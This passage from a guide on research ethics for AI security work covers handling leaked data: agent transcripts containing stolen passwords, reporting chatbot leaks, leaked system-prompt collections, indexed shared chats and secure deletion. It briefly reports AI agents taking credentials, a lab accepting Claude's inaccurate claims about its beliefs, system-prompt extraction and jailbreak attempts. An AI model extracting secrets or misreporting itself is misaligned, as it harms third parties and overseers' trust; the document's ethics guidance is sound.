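The people whose data was taken have good reason to want it deleted, because any copy could be stolen or misused. A laboratory may want to keep it as evidence for the victim, but also for research, since transcripts of a model misbehaving are valuable. Anthropic learned from its replays, for example, that in July it had been too ready to accept Claude's claims about what Claude believed. But a replay that starts after the agent has read a password copies the password into a new transcript, unless someone has masked it first. The need to keep evidence for the victim doesn't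 justify using the victim's data in experiments.

Investigators want more than the victims may want released. Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't provided the logs he had asked for, and argued that without them no outsider could test its claim that its usual safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic had said that it was withholding most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations, and later published the one about the malicious package. Both positions are reasonable. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts for an initial eight weeks, which allows an independent check without publishing anyone's records. Casar still can't examine the transcripts himself, though his staff could read masked copies at the company's offices.

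A possible lawsuit is another reason to delay deletion. In US civil cases, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise a party that destroys it. Under the GDPR, people who need their data for a legal claim can ask the controller to keep it but stop using it, instead of erasing it. A laboratory that knowingly stores a transcript containing those people's details is probably a controller, even though no employee chose to collect them.

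The laboratory can avoid much of the conflict by separating the record of what happened from the data itself. The working copy of a transcript can keep every command and when it ran, with labels replacing secrets and personal details. An outside law firm or forensic company can hold the sealed original and open it only for the victim, an investigator or a court. The victim should receive a copy of whatever the agent took and a list of everyone who has had access to it.

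The laboratory can keep even less of a credential. Once the owner has replaced it, the laboratory can keep only its hash, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can practically work out a long random key from its hash, but the key's owner can compute the same code and confirm a match. That would have been enough to connect OpenAI's files with Hugging Face's. Hashing doesn't protect phone numbers, because a computer can quickly try all ten billion ten-digit combinations.

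The victim shouldn't decide alone when the sealed copy is deleted. A company might prefer that nobody could prove how many of its customers' records it had lost, while those customers might need the proof. The laboratory could agree on a date with the victim and tell any regulator involved before deleting the copy. A fixed period like Portugal's ten days after the repair would be too short, since the Australian documents came out more than two months after Services Australia confirmed the flaw.

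The laboratory should immediately remove transcripts containing third-party data from its training data, whatever date it has set for deleting them. Companies train models partly on records of earlier runs, and a new model could memorise a stranger's password or medical note from them.

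## Reporting, publishing and reusing leaked data

Once researchers have their evidence, they have to decide whom to tell. For the recruitment agency's chatbot, they could tell OpenAI, the agency or the candidates in the spreadsheet. The teams that studied custom chatbots either reported telling only the platform or did not report telling anyone.

### Who can act on the news

Reporting only to the platform is easier than contacting each builder, since a study may involve hundreds of builders, many of whom the researcher knows only by a display name. OpenAI also has staff who handle security reports, and one fix can protect every builder.

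Reporting to the platform is also enough when only the platform can fix the problem. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) describes a flaw that let someone who opened several GPTs in turn read all of their files from the last one, however carefully the other builders had written their instructions. Shen and colleagues found that the GPT Store also sent details of builders' files to visitors' browsers, and builders had no setting to stop it.

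The agency needs to know about the leak even if OpenAI has already repaired the platform. Someone else may have copied the calendar password before the repair, so the agency has to change it, and OpenAI doesn't know whether the spreadsheet contains real people's data.

The agency should normally tell the candidates, because it knows who they are and how to reach them, and a call from a researcher would sound much like fraud. Under the GDPR, the agency must tell them without undue delay if the leak is likely to put them at high risk. If the agency refuses to act and someone is in real danger, for instance because the file gives the address of a person hiding from a violent partner, the researcher should go to the data-protection authority or the police.

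*Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller et al., 2026) suggests deciding whom to notify based on how harmful a finding is, how confident the researcher is in it, and whether the recipient can act on it. The study covers research on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers, usually with the source files that produce them. Many authors don't realise that anyone can download those files, which may contain passwords, links to private documents and rude comments about colleagues. An author can cancel a password but can't normally remove a comment, because arXiv keeps old versions.

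Three teams had searched these files for sensitive material. Two warned the authors, and the third didn't and gave no reason. Pennekamp and colleagues conclude that the warnings were still worthwhile, but caution that warning people about something they can't fix may leave them distressed and helpless. Two of these four researchers had worked on one of the studies that sent warnings, so they weren't neutral judges, but their distinction between problems that recipients can and can't fix is sensible. It suggests the following order for chatbot research.

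| What leaked | Who can do something | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Details that the platform's software exposes for every chatbot | The platform | The platform |
| A password or key in a builder's instructions | The builder, or the service that issued it | The builder at once, then the platform |
| A builder's file about private people | The builder can remove it and warn them; the platform can close the leak | Both, asking the builder to tell the people |
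| A stranger's conversation | The platform, which knows whose account it came from | The platform, asking it to tell the user |
| An embarrassing remark of uncertain authorship | Probably nobody | Often nobody |

Researchers who find exposed data should tell the company responsible before they tell the press. In 2010 a group calling itself Goatse Security found that an AT&T web service gave out the email addresses of iPad users. The group collected 114,000 addresses and passed them to the news site Gawker without contacting AT&T. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana et al., 2017) calls this unethical because the group took far more data than it needed to prove the flaw and shared it before AT&T could act. A court sentenced one member to 41 months in prison, but an appeals court later threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case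 in the wrong state.

### What the report should carry

A report to the platform should identify the chatbot and the account the researcher used, give the steps that reproduce the leak, include a masked fragment of the leaked data and a list of copies, and propose a publication date.

The message to the builder can be much shorter. The agency needs to know that its chatbot revealed a password and part of a spreadsheet, that it should change the password first, and how to check that the sender is genuine. The named builder may be a contractor who set up the chatbot for someone else, so the researcher should ask who is responsible for the data before describing it in detail.

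Neither message should have the spreadsheet attached. Email leaves copies in several mailboxes, and a bounty platform's staff may also see the report. The researcher can describe the rows and offer to send them through an encrypted channel if the owner wants them. Many organisations list a security contact, sometimes with an encryption key, in a file on their website called security.txt. A general inbox is a poor substitute, as OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal showed, so a researcher who has to use one should also telephone.

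The wording of a warning also matters. Pennekamp and colleagues cite research in which messages that mentioned legal duties were effective at getting a response. But such messages can also provoke severe reactions, and recipients may mistake a badly written warning for spam. A researcher can mention the agency's 72-hour deadline under the GDPR as useful information, but should keep it well separated from any mention of payment or publication.

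### Redacting the paper

Removing names does little to protect people if a paper quotes them word for word, since a reader can paste the quote into a search engine. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a review of 727 Reddit studies, in which 9.4% included identifiable usernames and 28.5% quoted users verbatim.

Removing usernames from a dataset may not hide who wrote the posts. *@GrokSet* (2026) contains 182,707 public threads in which people on the social network X talked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Its compilers replaced usernames with numbered labels and removed links but kept the text of the posts, so a search on X could still lead to the writer. This treatment would be much less adequate for a leaked private chat, because the people on X knew they were posting in public.

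A researcher can paraphrase leaked text instead of quoting it, then search for the paraphrase to see whether the original comes up. Exact wording is rarely necessary when the finding is that a file leaked. To show how a builder phrased a refusal, the researcher can print an invented refusal of the same type.

Pictures need similar care. AHRECS's *Ethical use of visual social media content in research publications* describes two teams that used images from social media. One blurred faces and usernames, including those of 14 people who had not given explicit permission, and was not entirely comfortable doing so. The other could not contact the people who posted the images, so it made up examples. A made-up example is also better than the cover of a leaked training manual with the title removed, because someone in the trade may still recognise the layout and colours. The cover of a published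 textbook reveals nothing private about the publisher, but together with the chatbot's subject it may identify who built the chatbot.

A description can also identify a firm without naming it, as Cybernews nearly did with the sex-doll manufacturer it described. Before publishing, the researcher can show the passage to someone in the same business and ask them to guess the firm.

Some findings are safer to report as counts. Pennekamp and colleagues give the example of a comment in a paper's source file that reads "we fudged certain numbers". It might be a confession, a joke or a note about a discarded draft, and nobody outside the team can tell who wrote it. Anyone who searched the public files for the phrase would find a list of named scientists.

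Researchers also have to redact the files they upload with their own papers. A study discussed by Pennekamp and colleagues found that 27% of the data uploaded with 600,000 arXiv submissions was not needed to produce the papers. An uncropped screenshot or a commented-out quotation in such files would also become public, and would be very hard to withdraw.

### What conferences ask for

Reviewers want to check a paper's evidence, which in AI security research is often other people's data. USENIX required papers submitted to its 2026 security symposium to include an ethics appendix and an open-science appendix. It warned that it would reject papers, even after accepting them, if their authors withheld materials without a satisfactory reason.

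USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) no longer requires an ethics appendix for the 2027 symposium, though it strongly encourages one. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper, and may ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds. The open-science appendix remains compulsory. In it, authors must say how to get their code, datasets and other materials, or explain why they can't provide them. USENIX accepts that some materials can't be public because of licences, the risk of misuse by attackers, or harm to the people studied.

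That exception covers publication, but USENIX still asks authors to show reviewers the withheld materials if at all possible, and promises to keep them confidential. Showing reviewers leaked personal data would disclose it to more strangers. Authors must use anonymous links that work throughout the review and have no tracking, so they couldn't record who had opened the candidates' spreadsheet. Researchers should rely on the separate allowance for legal constraints, explain that they won't submit the raw data, and give reviewers a substitute.

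ACM CCS, the main security conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, included appendices for open science and ethical considerations in its 2026 paper template. According to the template, approval by an ethics board is neither strictly necessary nor always enough to show that a study was ethical, and authors should consider more than compliance. It refers them to USENIX's 2026 ethics policy for detailed guidance.

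Making the ethics appendix optional spares researchers with harmless papers a page of formalities. It could also remove useful information, because much of what outsiders know about how teams handled builders' files comes from ethics statements. A team that collected leaked data should write an ethics statement even if the conference doesn't require it.

### Releasing a substitute for the data

A team can publish its testing program along with its own chatbot, loaded with invented files, for others to attack. For each real chatbot tested, the team can release a random ID, the chatbot's type and whether it leaked data. Readers can then recalculate the reported percentages without learning which chatbots are vulnerable.

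*Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) used three public collections of chatbot conversations. The researchers released labels for each conversation and the numbers behind their figures, but no message text, and referred readers to the original publishers for the text. Others can therefore check the analysis without the researchers republishing the conversations.

In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for private details in 100,342 conversations that people had shared through public links. They promised not to publish any of the text, even redacted. The paper still earned the labels "Available" and "Functional" for its supporting materials, so a team can meet a venue's standards without releasing its data.

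Readers do lose the chance to check the figures when a collection like this is deleted. The team used a model to estimate that 8.1% of the conversations contained private information, and compared its judgements with those of three experts on 200 conversations. The experts' majority view was that 100 of these contained private information. The model missed 31 of them and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 14% of the whole collection, however few conversations really contained anything private. The 200 therefore can't have been typical of the rest, and outsiders can't use them to correct the 8.1%. Before deleting such a collection, a team could let an independent researcher check a random sample on the team's own secure computers.

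### Using what someone else has leaked

Thomas and colleagues define data of illicit origin as data obtained by exploiting a security flaw, disclosed accidentally by its owner, or leaked without authorisation by someone with access. They reviewed more than 20 peer-reviewed papers that used such data, including studies of stolen passwords, and found that few recorded ethics board approval.

Researchers most often argued that the data was already public, so studying it did no further harm. They added that criminals were using the data and that defenders who ignored it would be at a disadvantage. Some said that no other source could show how people really choose passwords. Others pointed out that earlier papers had used the same data, which is a weak argument because the earlier researchers might have been wrong.

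The first argument holds only if the research doesn't make the data easier to find or to connect with a person. The password researcher Joseph Bonneau took care not to publish any user data that wasn't already public. Thomas and colleagues infer from his position that it is also unethical to make a leaked database more available. Some researchers studying criminal forums had done this by re-releasing leaked databases, including private messages.

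The argument that leaked data is the only source needs checking each time. After hackers published the entire contents of the crowdfunding site Patreon in 2015, two researchers who were already studying the site decided not to use the leak. They could collect what they needed from Patreon's public pages, and the leak mixed public material with private messages that they might read by accident.

Using stolen data without the consent of the people in it can also make the theft seem respectable. Thomas and colleagues therefore want an ethics board to review such studies even when the data is public. They recommend against releasing the raw data and suggest limiting any sharing to verified researchers under a written agreement.

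The harm can be severe. In 2015 hackers released the customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The Research Whisperer's *Ethics in an age of data breaches* (2018) quotes a study that connected the release with several suicides and noted that it exposed some people to the death penalty in countries that punish homosexuality. That study included precautions against identifying people, but another paper on the same records didn't discuss ethics.

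### Collections of system prompts

Several public collections on GitHub hold system prompts that people say they extracted from AI products. Some cover the big companies' own chatbots and others cover custom GPTs. The best known, CL4R1T4S, belongs to a jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator and presents it as a transparency project.

Most leaked prompts fit the definition of illicit origin. Researchers who study prompts from an existing collection, as Liang and colleagues did for part of their benchmark, don't have to attack anyone's chatbot. But if they copy the prompts into a new benchmark, the copy will remain after the chatbot's builder gets the original taken down. Researchers can avoid this by publishing measurements instead, such as the length of each prompt and whether it contains a refusal. They should also scan a collection for passwords before using it and warn the owners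 of any they find, without trying the passwords.

Prompts in a collection may also be partly invented. If several people independently extracted the same text, that is fairly good evidence that it is real, and publication by the company confirms it. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. Researchers studying how large companies write prompts may not need leaked versions when official texts like these are available.

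People who publish extracted prompts argue that the public has a right to know what instructions a widely used chatbot follows. The case of Grok supports them. In February 2025, users found that its prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok, and was working for Trump's administration at the time. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's prompts itself. Without the February extraction, users would probably have kept getting filtered answers without knowing why.

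The argument for disclosure is much weaker for the recruitment agency. Few people depend on its chatbot, and its prompt is mostly ordinary business text. If the prompt included an instruction to discourage applicants over 50, publishing that instruction would serve the public. Publishing the rest of the prompt, let alone the calendar password, would add nothing. The argument therefore depends on how an instruction affects the people who use the chatbot, and it rarely justifies posting hundreds of builders' prompts in full.

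Prompts also only partly explain a chatbot's behaviour, much of which comes from training. A researcher who suspects that the agency's chatbot discriminates by age could test this directly, without the hidden prompt, by sending it applications that differ only in age.

### The conversations that Google indexed

The ChatGPT conversations that appeared in Google's search results in 2025 were disclosed by accident, though the users had created the links to them. Morris (2025) reports in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI called the option that made them searchable a "short-lived experiment".

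Published counts range from a few thousand to more than 130,000, mainly because people counted different things. *100,000 ChatGPT chats leaked via Google Search* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Fast Company's first count was far too low. The larger figures come from 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* and *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*, and from the investigative newsletter Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025). The Washington Post later analysed its own set, and the blog post *ChatGPT usage* reproduces its method.

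| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Company | ChatGPT conversations in Google's results | About 4,500 |
| 404 Media | ChatGPT conversations that one researcher collected | Nearly 100,000 |
| Digital Digging | Conversations that disappeared from Google's results | Nearly 50,000 |
| Digital Digging | Conversations still in the Internet Archive | Over 100,000 |
| 404 Media | Conversations from several chatbots in the Internet Archive | More than 130,000 |
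| Washington Post | ChatGPT conversations downloaded from the Internet Archive | 93,268 |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Conversations collected from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot | 102,627, of which 88,733 from ChatGPT |

These sets almost certainly overlap, so adding them up would count some conversations more than once. Together they support an estimate of roughly 100,000 exposed ChatGPT conversations, a tiny fraction of the service's total traffic. Removing the conversations from Google didn't make them private, because the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, still had them. The Archive told Digital Digging that OpenAI had not asked it to exclude them.

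The Washington Post used 47,000 of the conversations, all in English and dating from June 2024 or later. Reviewers sorted a random 500 by topic, with a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points, and the newspaper classified 2,000 with AI. About half of the downloaded conversations met the newspaper's criteria, so downloading about 4,000 at random would have supplied those 2,000. Counting something rare, such as phone numbers, requires a larger sample.

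Mollaeefar and colleagues took more care than anyone else known to have handled these conversations. A program replaced recognisable details such as email addresses with codes, and a language model on the team's own machine did the analysis, so no text went to an outside company. People read only the 200 test conversations. Estimating a rate of 8% to within one percentage point would have required only about 2,800 conversations. But the team also wanted to study the most serious disclosures, such as passwords and identifiable health records, and a sample of that size would have contained about seven of them.

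Two of the team's decisions are less convincing. They withheld details of how they found the links to stop others from repeating the collection. This probably achieved little. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of shared conversations from five platforms, had already described how to find such links through the Internet Archive, and its compilers were still adding new ones. The ethics section also doesn't mention warning anyone, although the model had found about 250 exposed passwords, access keys and similar secrets. The researchers could have sent the affected links to the companies without reading the conversations, and the companies could have told the account holders.

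This case shows that data isn't open to any use just because it is already public. A person who sends a colleague a link to a conversation doesn't expect a newspaper to read it. Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data*, which summarises the Post's article, notes that some users may not have known their conversations would be preserved. Even people who post openly often expect their posts to be used less widely than researchers assume. In a survey of Twitter users that Pennekamp and colleagues cite, 61.2% didn't know that researchers used tweets, and 64.9% thought researchers should ask permission first.

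Public availability lowers the added risk of a study that only counts things, and it often makes the study lawful. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a collection of posts by AI agents on the Moltbook site, relies on this reasoning but acknowledges that the agents' owners may not have expected anyone to archive the posts. This is a smaller problem than it is for private chats because the site was built for public viewing, although an agent can repeat things its owner told it in confidence.

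*The Prompt Triangle* (2026), a plan for a study of how programmers use AI, sets a better test. The researchers will include a public conversation only after checking that its author meant to share it publicly. A ChatGPT exchange that a programmer pasted into a GitHub discussion would qualify, but a conversation about someone's marriage problems that turned up in a Google search would not, even though both were equally easy to open.

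Researchers who need private conversations can ask users to donate them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used chat histories that participants donated with explicit consent, and the researchers promised not to release them. Volunteers may leave out their most sensitive chats, but people who share links to their chats are not typical users either.

The problem recurred in July 2026, when Reddit users found that a particular search phrase brought up shared conversations with Claude, some of which reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that people who share a conversation make it public and that third parties may archive it (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*). The search soon stopped working, but many of the links still opened. A researcher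 who finds such conversations should send the search phrase to the company and ask it to disable the links and notify the people who shared them. Removing the Internet Archive's copies requires a separate request.

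## Storing, deleting or keeping what was collected

A researcher can report a leak, publish a paper that quotes none of it, and still have the data. After the test of the recruitment agency's chatbot, the researcher has three candidates' details and a calendar password. They may remember one chat and one screenshot, but there are usually more copies, some on other people's computers.

### Where the copies are

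Researchers should list the copies while the study is running, because they will forget some of them later.

| Copy | Can the researcher erase it? |
|---|---|
| Files, screenshots and script logs on the researcher's computer | Yes, though traces may stay on the drive |
| Backups and synchronised folders | Usually, but many services keep deleted files for weeks |
| The chat in the tester's account | Only from the account |
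| The platform's own logs | No |
| The report and its attachments | No, but the researcher can ask the recipient to |
| Co-authors' computers, mailboxes and shared documents | Only if each co-author does it |
| A search index built from the data | Yes, by deleting the whole index |
| A model trained on the data | Only by deleting the model |
| An outside AI service that sorted or summarised the data | No, and its retention terms decide how long the copy lasts |
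| Transcripts of the researcher's own AI agents | Yes, apart from the copy at the company that runs the model |
| Collections that other people have published | No |

Deleting a chat removes it from the tester's account, but the platform decides when to erase its own copy. OpenAI normally does this within 30 days. But in May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have erased, and the obligation lasted until September. A researcher who deleted the agency's chat that June could truthfully report the deletion even though OpenAI still had the candidates' phone numbers.

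Platforms may also keep security tests longer than ordinary chats. As of 2025, Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if its safety systems flagged them as breaking its usage policy. Those systems are quite likely to flag a chat full of jailbreak attempts.

A vulnerability report can also contain a copy of the collected data. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, written for organisations that want to receive reports, includes a sample form with room for screenshots and video. A tester who attaches an uncropped screenshot passes any personal details it shows to everyone who handles the report. The recipient may also have a duty to keep records. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, China requires makers of network products, network operators and platforms that collect vulnerability reports to keep their logs of incoming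 reports for at least six months. If those logs include the text of a report, a phone number in it could remain there after the researcher deletes their own copy.

A researcher who deletes collected documents but overlooks the search index may still have much of the text. Many AI search tools turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues showed that software could reconstruct 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings.

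Nobody can reliably remove one person's details from a model trained on them, so the researcher has to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete the models it had built from users' photos, as well as the photos of users who had closed their accounts. A researcher who trains a small classifier on leaked chats should expect to delete the classifier along with the chats.

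Researchers cannot control who copies a collection once it is published. Liang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, contains 233 prompts copied from a public collection of leaked prompts.

### Storage during the study

Keeping a file out of a backup is much easier than removing it later, so the researcher should decide where leaked data will go before sending the first question. A good arrangement is a single encrypted folder with its own key, excluded from backups, cloud synchronisation and the computer's search function. The test scripts should save their logs there too.

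Researchers should run tests from an account separate from their everyday one, and switch off the settings that allow training on chats and carry details from one conversation to another. An AI coding assistant working in the study folder may send the contents of files to the company that runs it, so it is safest to keep the encrypted folder closed while using one.

Two people need access to the original data: the researcher who collected it and a colleague who can later check that it was deleted. The rest of the team can work from a version that replaces names and numbers with labels. The researcher can delete all but the first few characters of the password on the first day, because those are enough for the agency to recognise it.

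Links used to share files can cause serious leaks. In 2023 Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of private files through a link they posted on GitHub to share training data. The link gave access to the whole storage account instead of the intended folder. The exposed files included backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. A team handling leaked data should give access only to named people, with an expiry date.

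### Choosing a deadline

Researchers and companies have tied deletion to several different events.

| Delete when | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment ends | Shortest storage | The company may not have looked at the report yet |
| The company accepts the report | The company has confirmed the flaw for itself | It may later dispute how serious the flaw was |
| The company fixes the flaw | Removes a copy that attackers can no longer get from the chatbot | Leaves no time to check the fix |
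| A set period after the fix | Allows a retest and last questions | The researcher may not hear about the fix in time |
| The paper appears | Lets the team answer reviewers | May take a year or more, and depends on the researcher's plans |

OpenAI's 2025 rule that testers delete exposed data immediately was stricter than any of these. Under NextJenSecurity's guide, researchers delete data after "disclosure", which could mean the private report or the public announcement. Those can be months apart, so a researcher who promises to delete data after disclosure should say which one they mean.

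The date of the fix is a sensible deadline for deleting personal details. Until OpenAI repairs the flaw, anyone can get the candidates' rows by asking the chatbot, so the researcher's copy adds little risk. After the repair, that copy may be the only leaked one left. It is also harder to replace then, which tempts researchers to keep it.

The model policy in the NCSC toolkit handles this well. Finders must securely delete everything they retrieved as soon as they no longer need it, or within one month of the fix, whichever comes first, unless data-protection law requires otherwise. The *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital trust in London, has the same clause. The first deadline usually matters more. If the agency confirms on the second day that the rows are genuine, the researcher no longer needs them and must delete them, even if the repair takes until summer.

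Setting one deletion deadline for all of a study's data is usually a mistake. The researcher can delete the password on the first day and the candidates' rows once the agency has confirmed them. The researcher can keep a masked record of what leaked until the paper is published, and can keep the log of their own actions for years because it contains nobody else's details.

### Making deletion believable

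Outsiders can't verify that data was deleted, but a researcher can make the claim much more credible by using a suitable erasure method, keeping a written log and having a second person check the deletion.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the usual reference on erasure, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). It describes sanitisation as a process that makes access to data infeasible for a given level of effort. The July 2025 draft suggests a certificate for each erased device, recording its serial number, the method, the tool and its version, how the result was verified, and who signed for it.

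That certificate suits a hard drive better than three rows in a chat, but a researcher can adapt it. A useful entry would record that on 29 April the researcher deleted an encrypted folder holding one screenshot and one script log with three people's details, destroyed the key, and found no backups. It would name the colleague who checked these steps and note that OpenAI's copy of the chat remained outside the researcher's control. It should leave out file names that contain a person's name.

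Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification, which checks whether the erasure command finished properly, from validation, which checks whether it dealt with the sensitive data. A researcher working alone can verify the deletion. The second person is more useful for validation, because the most likely failure is a copy nobody thought of. That person should start from the inventory and ask each co-author about every line.

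At the start of the study, the researcher can add a canary, a unique invented name, to every file that holds leaked data. After the deletion, the colleague searches the team's computers, mailboxes and shared folders for that name to find any remaining copies. The name is invented because searching for a real candidate's name would require someone to keep it. The search will miss screenshots and closed backups, so it doesn't replace the inventory.

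**Erasing the file.** Dragging a file to the bin and emptying it usually leaves the contents on the drive until something else overwrites them. Chandramouli and Hibbard sort stronger methods by how hard the data is to recover:

- *Clear* protects against simple recovery through the device's normal connection, for example by overwriting the data.
- *Purge* defeats advanced laboratory techniques but may leave the device usable.
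- *Destroy* also defeats those techniques and leaves the device unusable.

Overwriting is less reliable on the flash storage in modern laptops, because the drive spreads data around and keeps spare space that the user can't reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, of which the user can address 900, so old data may remain in the other 124. They also advise against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, which adds very little protection, and prefer sanitising a whole device to sanitising part of it.

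Few researchers will wipe a whole laptop to delete three phone numbers, so cryptographic erase is more practical. If the data was encrypted from the start, the researcher can destroy the key, which makes the data unreadable. This method may also be the only option for cloud storage, where the customer can't reach the physical drive.

The encrypted folder has to exist before the test. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on this method if sensitive data reached the device before encryption began, or if nobody knows whether it did. Every copy of the key has to be destroyed, including any in a backup or with a third party. They are also wary of encryption software that stores its keys on the same drive, and recommend combining this method with another unless the owner is confident that every copy of the key is gone.

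According to NIST's 26 September 2025 announcement of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the new edition replaces most technical instructions with a recommendation to follow IEEE 2883, an engineering standard, or another approved standard. The exception is cryptographic erase, for which the new edition adds guidance, including on when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. Researchers should therefore stop citing the 2014 edition, on which many university policies were based.

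The effort put into deletion should match how sensitive the data is. For three phone numbers on an encrypted laptop, deleting the files, emptying the bin and checking the backups is probably enough. A folder of strangers' medical conversations should have its own encryption key from the first day.

### Reasons to keep the data

The NCSC advises companies to check a report by following its steps, and to go back to the finder if they can't reproduce the flaw. The finder therefore has a reason to keep the steps and a masked fragment until the company has confirmed the leak. There is less reason to keep the rows, since the agency already has the spreadsheet.

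**Someone may need to warn the people affected.** The researcher needs to keep a list of their names only if nobody else has one. An agency whose records were exposed, for example, already knows whom to call. But if the data was on a server with no obvious owner, deleting it immediately could leave nobody able to warn the victims. The researcher should then keep the contact details, or the server's address, until a national response team has taken over.

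**Other researchers may want to repeat the work.** Once OpenAI has fixed the flaw, nobody can run the same test again, but another team can run the published script on its own chatbot, ideally on a version of the system that still has the flaw. It learns more about the flaw that way than by reading the same three rows of collected data.

Research funders often expect much longer storage than security policies allow. The DFG, Germany's main research funder, normally expects researchers to keep the data behind a publication for ten years, whereas Portugal's law lets them keep collected data for only ten days after the vulnerability is fixed. The DFG accepts shorter periods for good reasons, and protecting the details of people who never agreed to take part is one. The researcher should get the university's written agreement before the study, because an undocumented exception can look like carelessness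 or worse.

**Deletion can hide misconduct.** A researcher who invented a leak could claim to have destroyed the data to protect the people in it. In 2015 *Science* retracted a widely reported study of whether canvassers could change voters' minds about same-sex marriage. Its lead author, Michael LaCour, could not produce the raw data and said he had destroyed it to protect the participants' confidentiality.

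LaCour's critics didn't need the participants' names, however. They found statistical patterns that real survey data would be unlikely to produce, and the survey company he had named told them it knew nothing about the project. For chatbot research, the equivalent check is asking the platform whether the test account sent the messages and the builder whether the leak was real. A researcher can make this possible by keeping the account identifier, the message times and the builder's written confirmation, which are better evidence than a spreadsheet that anyone could make up.

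**Researchers may need evidence of what they took.** A company might claim that a researcher took three hundred rows when they took three. The platform's logs and a record written at the time are better evidence against this than the data itself, which some people feel safer keeping. A file with three rows doesn't show that there was never a larger one. Researchers should keep such records even if the test found nothing, as NextJenSecurity recommends, because activity that led nowhere can still prompt an investigation.

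**A court case may require preservation.** If a lawsuit is likely, the duty to keep evidence can override a promise to delete. The researcher should stop deleting, tell a lawyer what exists and let the lawyer hold it. The conflict is sharpest for someone relying on Portugal's exemption, who could lose that protection by missing its ten-day deletion deadline but could be harmed in a US court by deleting. A written log can't resolve this, so the researcher needs legal advice before the deadline. Even without a lawsuit, it is worth asking the university's records office before erasing anything. NIST's draft gives US agencies similar advice because federal records law restricts what they may destroy.

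### Reasons to delete it

The candidates gain nothing from the researcher's copy and bear the risk that someone will steal it. Microsoft's exposed link shows that competent AI researchers can accidentally leak their own files. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that in some jurisdictions losing control of sensitive information counts as a data breach, even if nobody is known to have read it. A researcher who loses a laptop containing data collected as evidence of a breach could therefore have to report that loss as a breach too.

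The other arguments concern the right to hold the data at all. The agency's candidates agreed to let a recruiter have their details, but nobody asked them about a security study. The strongest justification for holding the data without their consent was the need to prove and fix the flaw, and that need ends once the proof is accepted and the repair is done. Possible future uses are too vague to replace it, because almost any data might be useful one day. Some countries also restrict copying. HackerOne's map lists a Lithuanian law that bars people looking for vulnerabilities from unnecessarily storing or copying an organisation's data.

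Researchers usually need to keep only the record of what they did, and the main reason to delete evidence is that it contains the candidates' details. Researchers who separate the two early can therefore usually keep the record and delete the details. They may need to keep the details as well if there is a lawsuit or if nobody else can identify the victims.

### Substitutes for the raw data

Counts are the safest record to keep, but they cover only what the researcher thought to count before deletion. If the team recorded that three rows leaked but not whether any contained health information, nobody can find out later. Before deleting the data, the team should go through it once with a list of likely questions and write down the answers.

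The testing script, kept with invented files, lets others repeat the method, but it can't show that the real output existed.

Redacted samples are more convincing but riskier. A masked row might show a two-word name, an eleven-digit number and a fourteen-word note, so a reviewer can see what leaked without learning whose it was. For free text such as the note, keeping only a description is safer.

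**A sealed copy.** A laboratory could leave a sealed original of its agents' transcripts with an outside firm. The same arrangement suits large or disputed studies, particularly when the owner of the data has a motive to deny the leak. It is hardly worth the trouble for three rows that the agency can check itself.

Sealing also gives the data to one more organisation, so the researcher should get the agency's agreement first. The holder needs written rules that state who may open the copy and the date to destroy it. If a third party holds the key, the researcher cannot complete a cryptographic erase alone, so the deletion log has to include that party's confirmation.

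A researcher can keep a hash of a long random key, and a laboratory can do the same with such keys taken by its agents, but a hash doesn't protect details that a computer can guess. In 2014 New York City released records of about 173 million taxi trips, with the drivers' licence numbers and the cabs' numbers replaced by hashes. Because there were few possible numbers, the software engineer Vijay Pandurangan was able to compute the hash of each one and recover the originals. Hashes of names, dates of birth and passwords that people chose themselves have the same weakness.

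Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, because nobody can test guesses without the key. The researcher can hash the candidates' numbers with a random key, send the key to the agency, and delete their own copy. The agency already has the numbers, so the key gives it no new information about the candidates. The agency can later use the key to confirm that the researcher's hashes match its spreadsheet.

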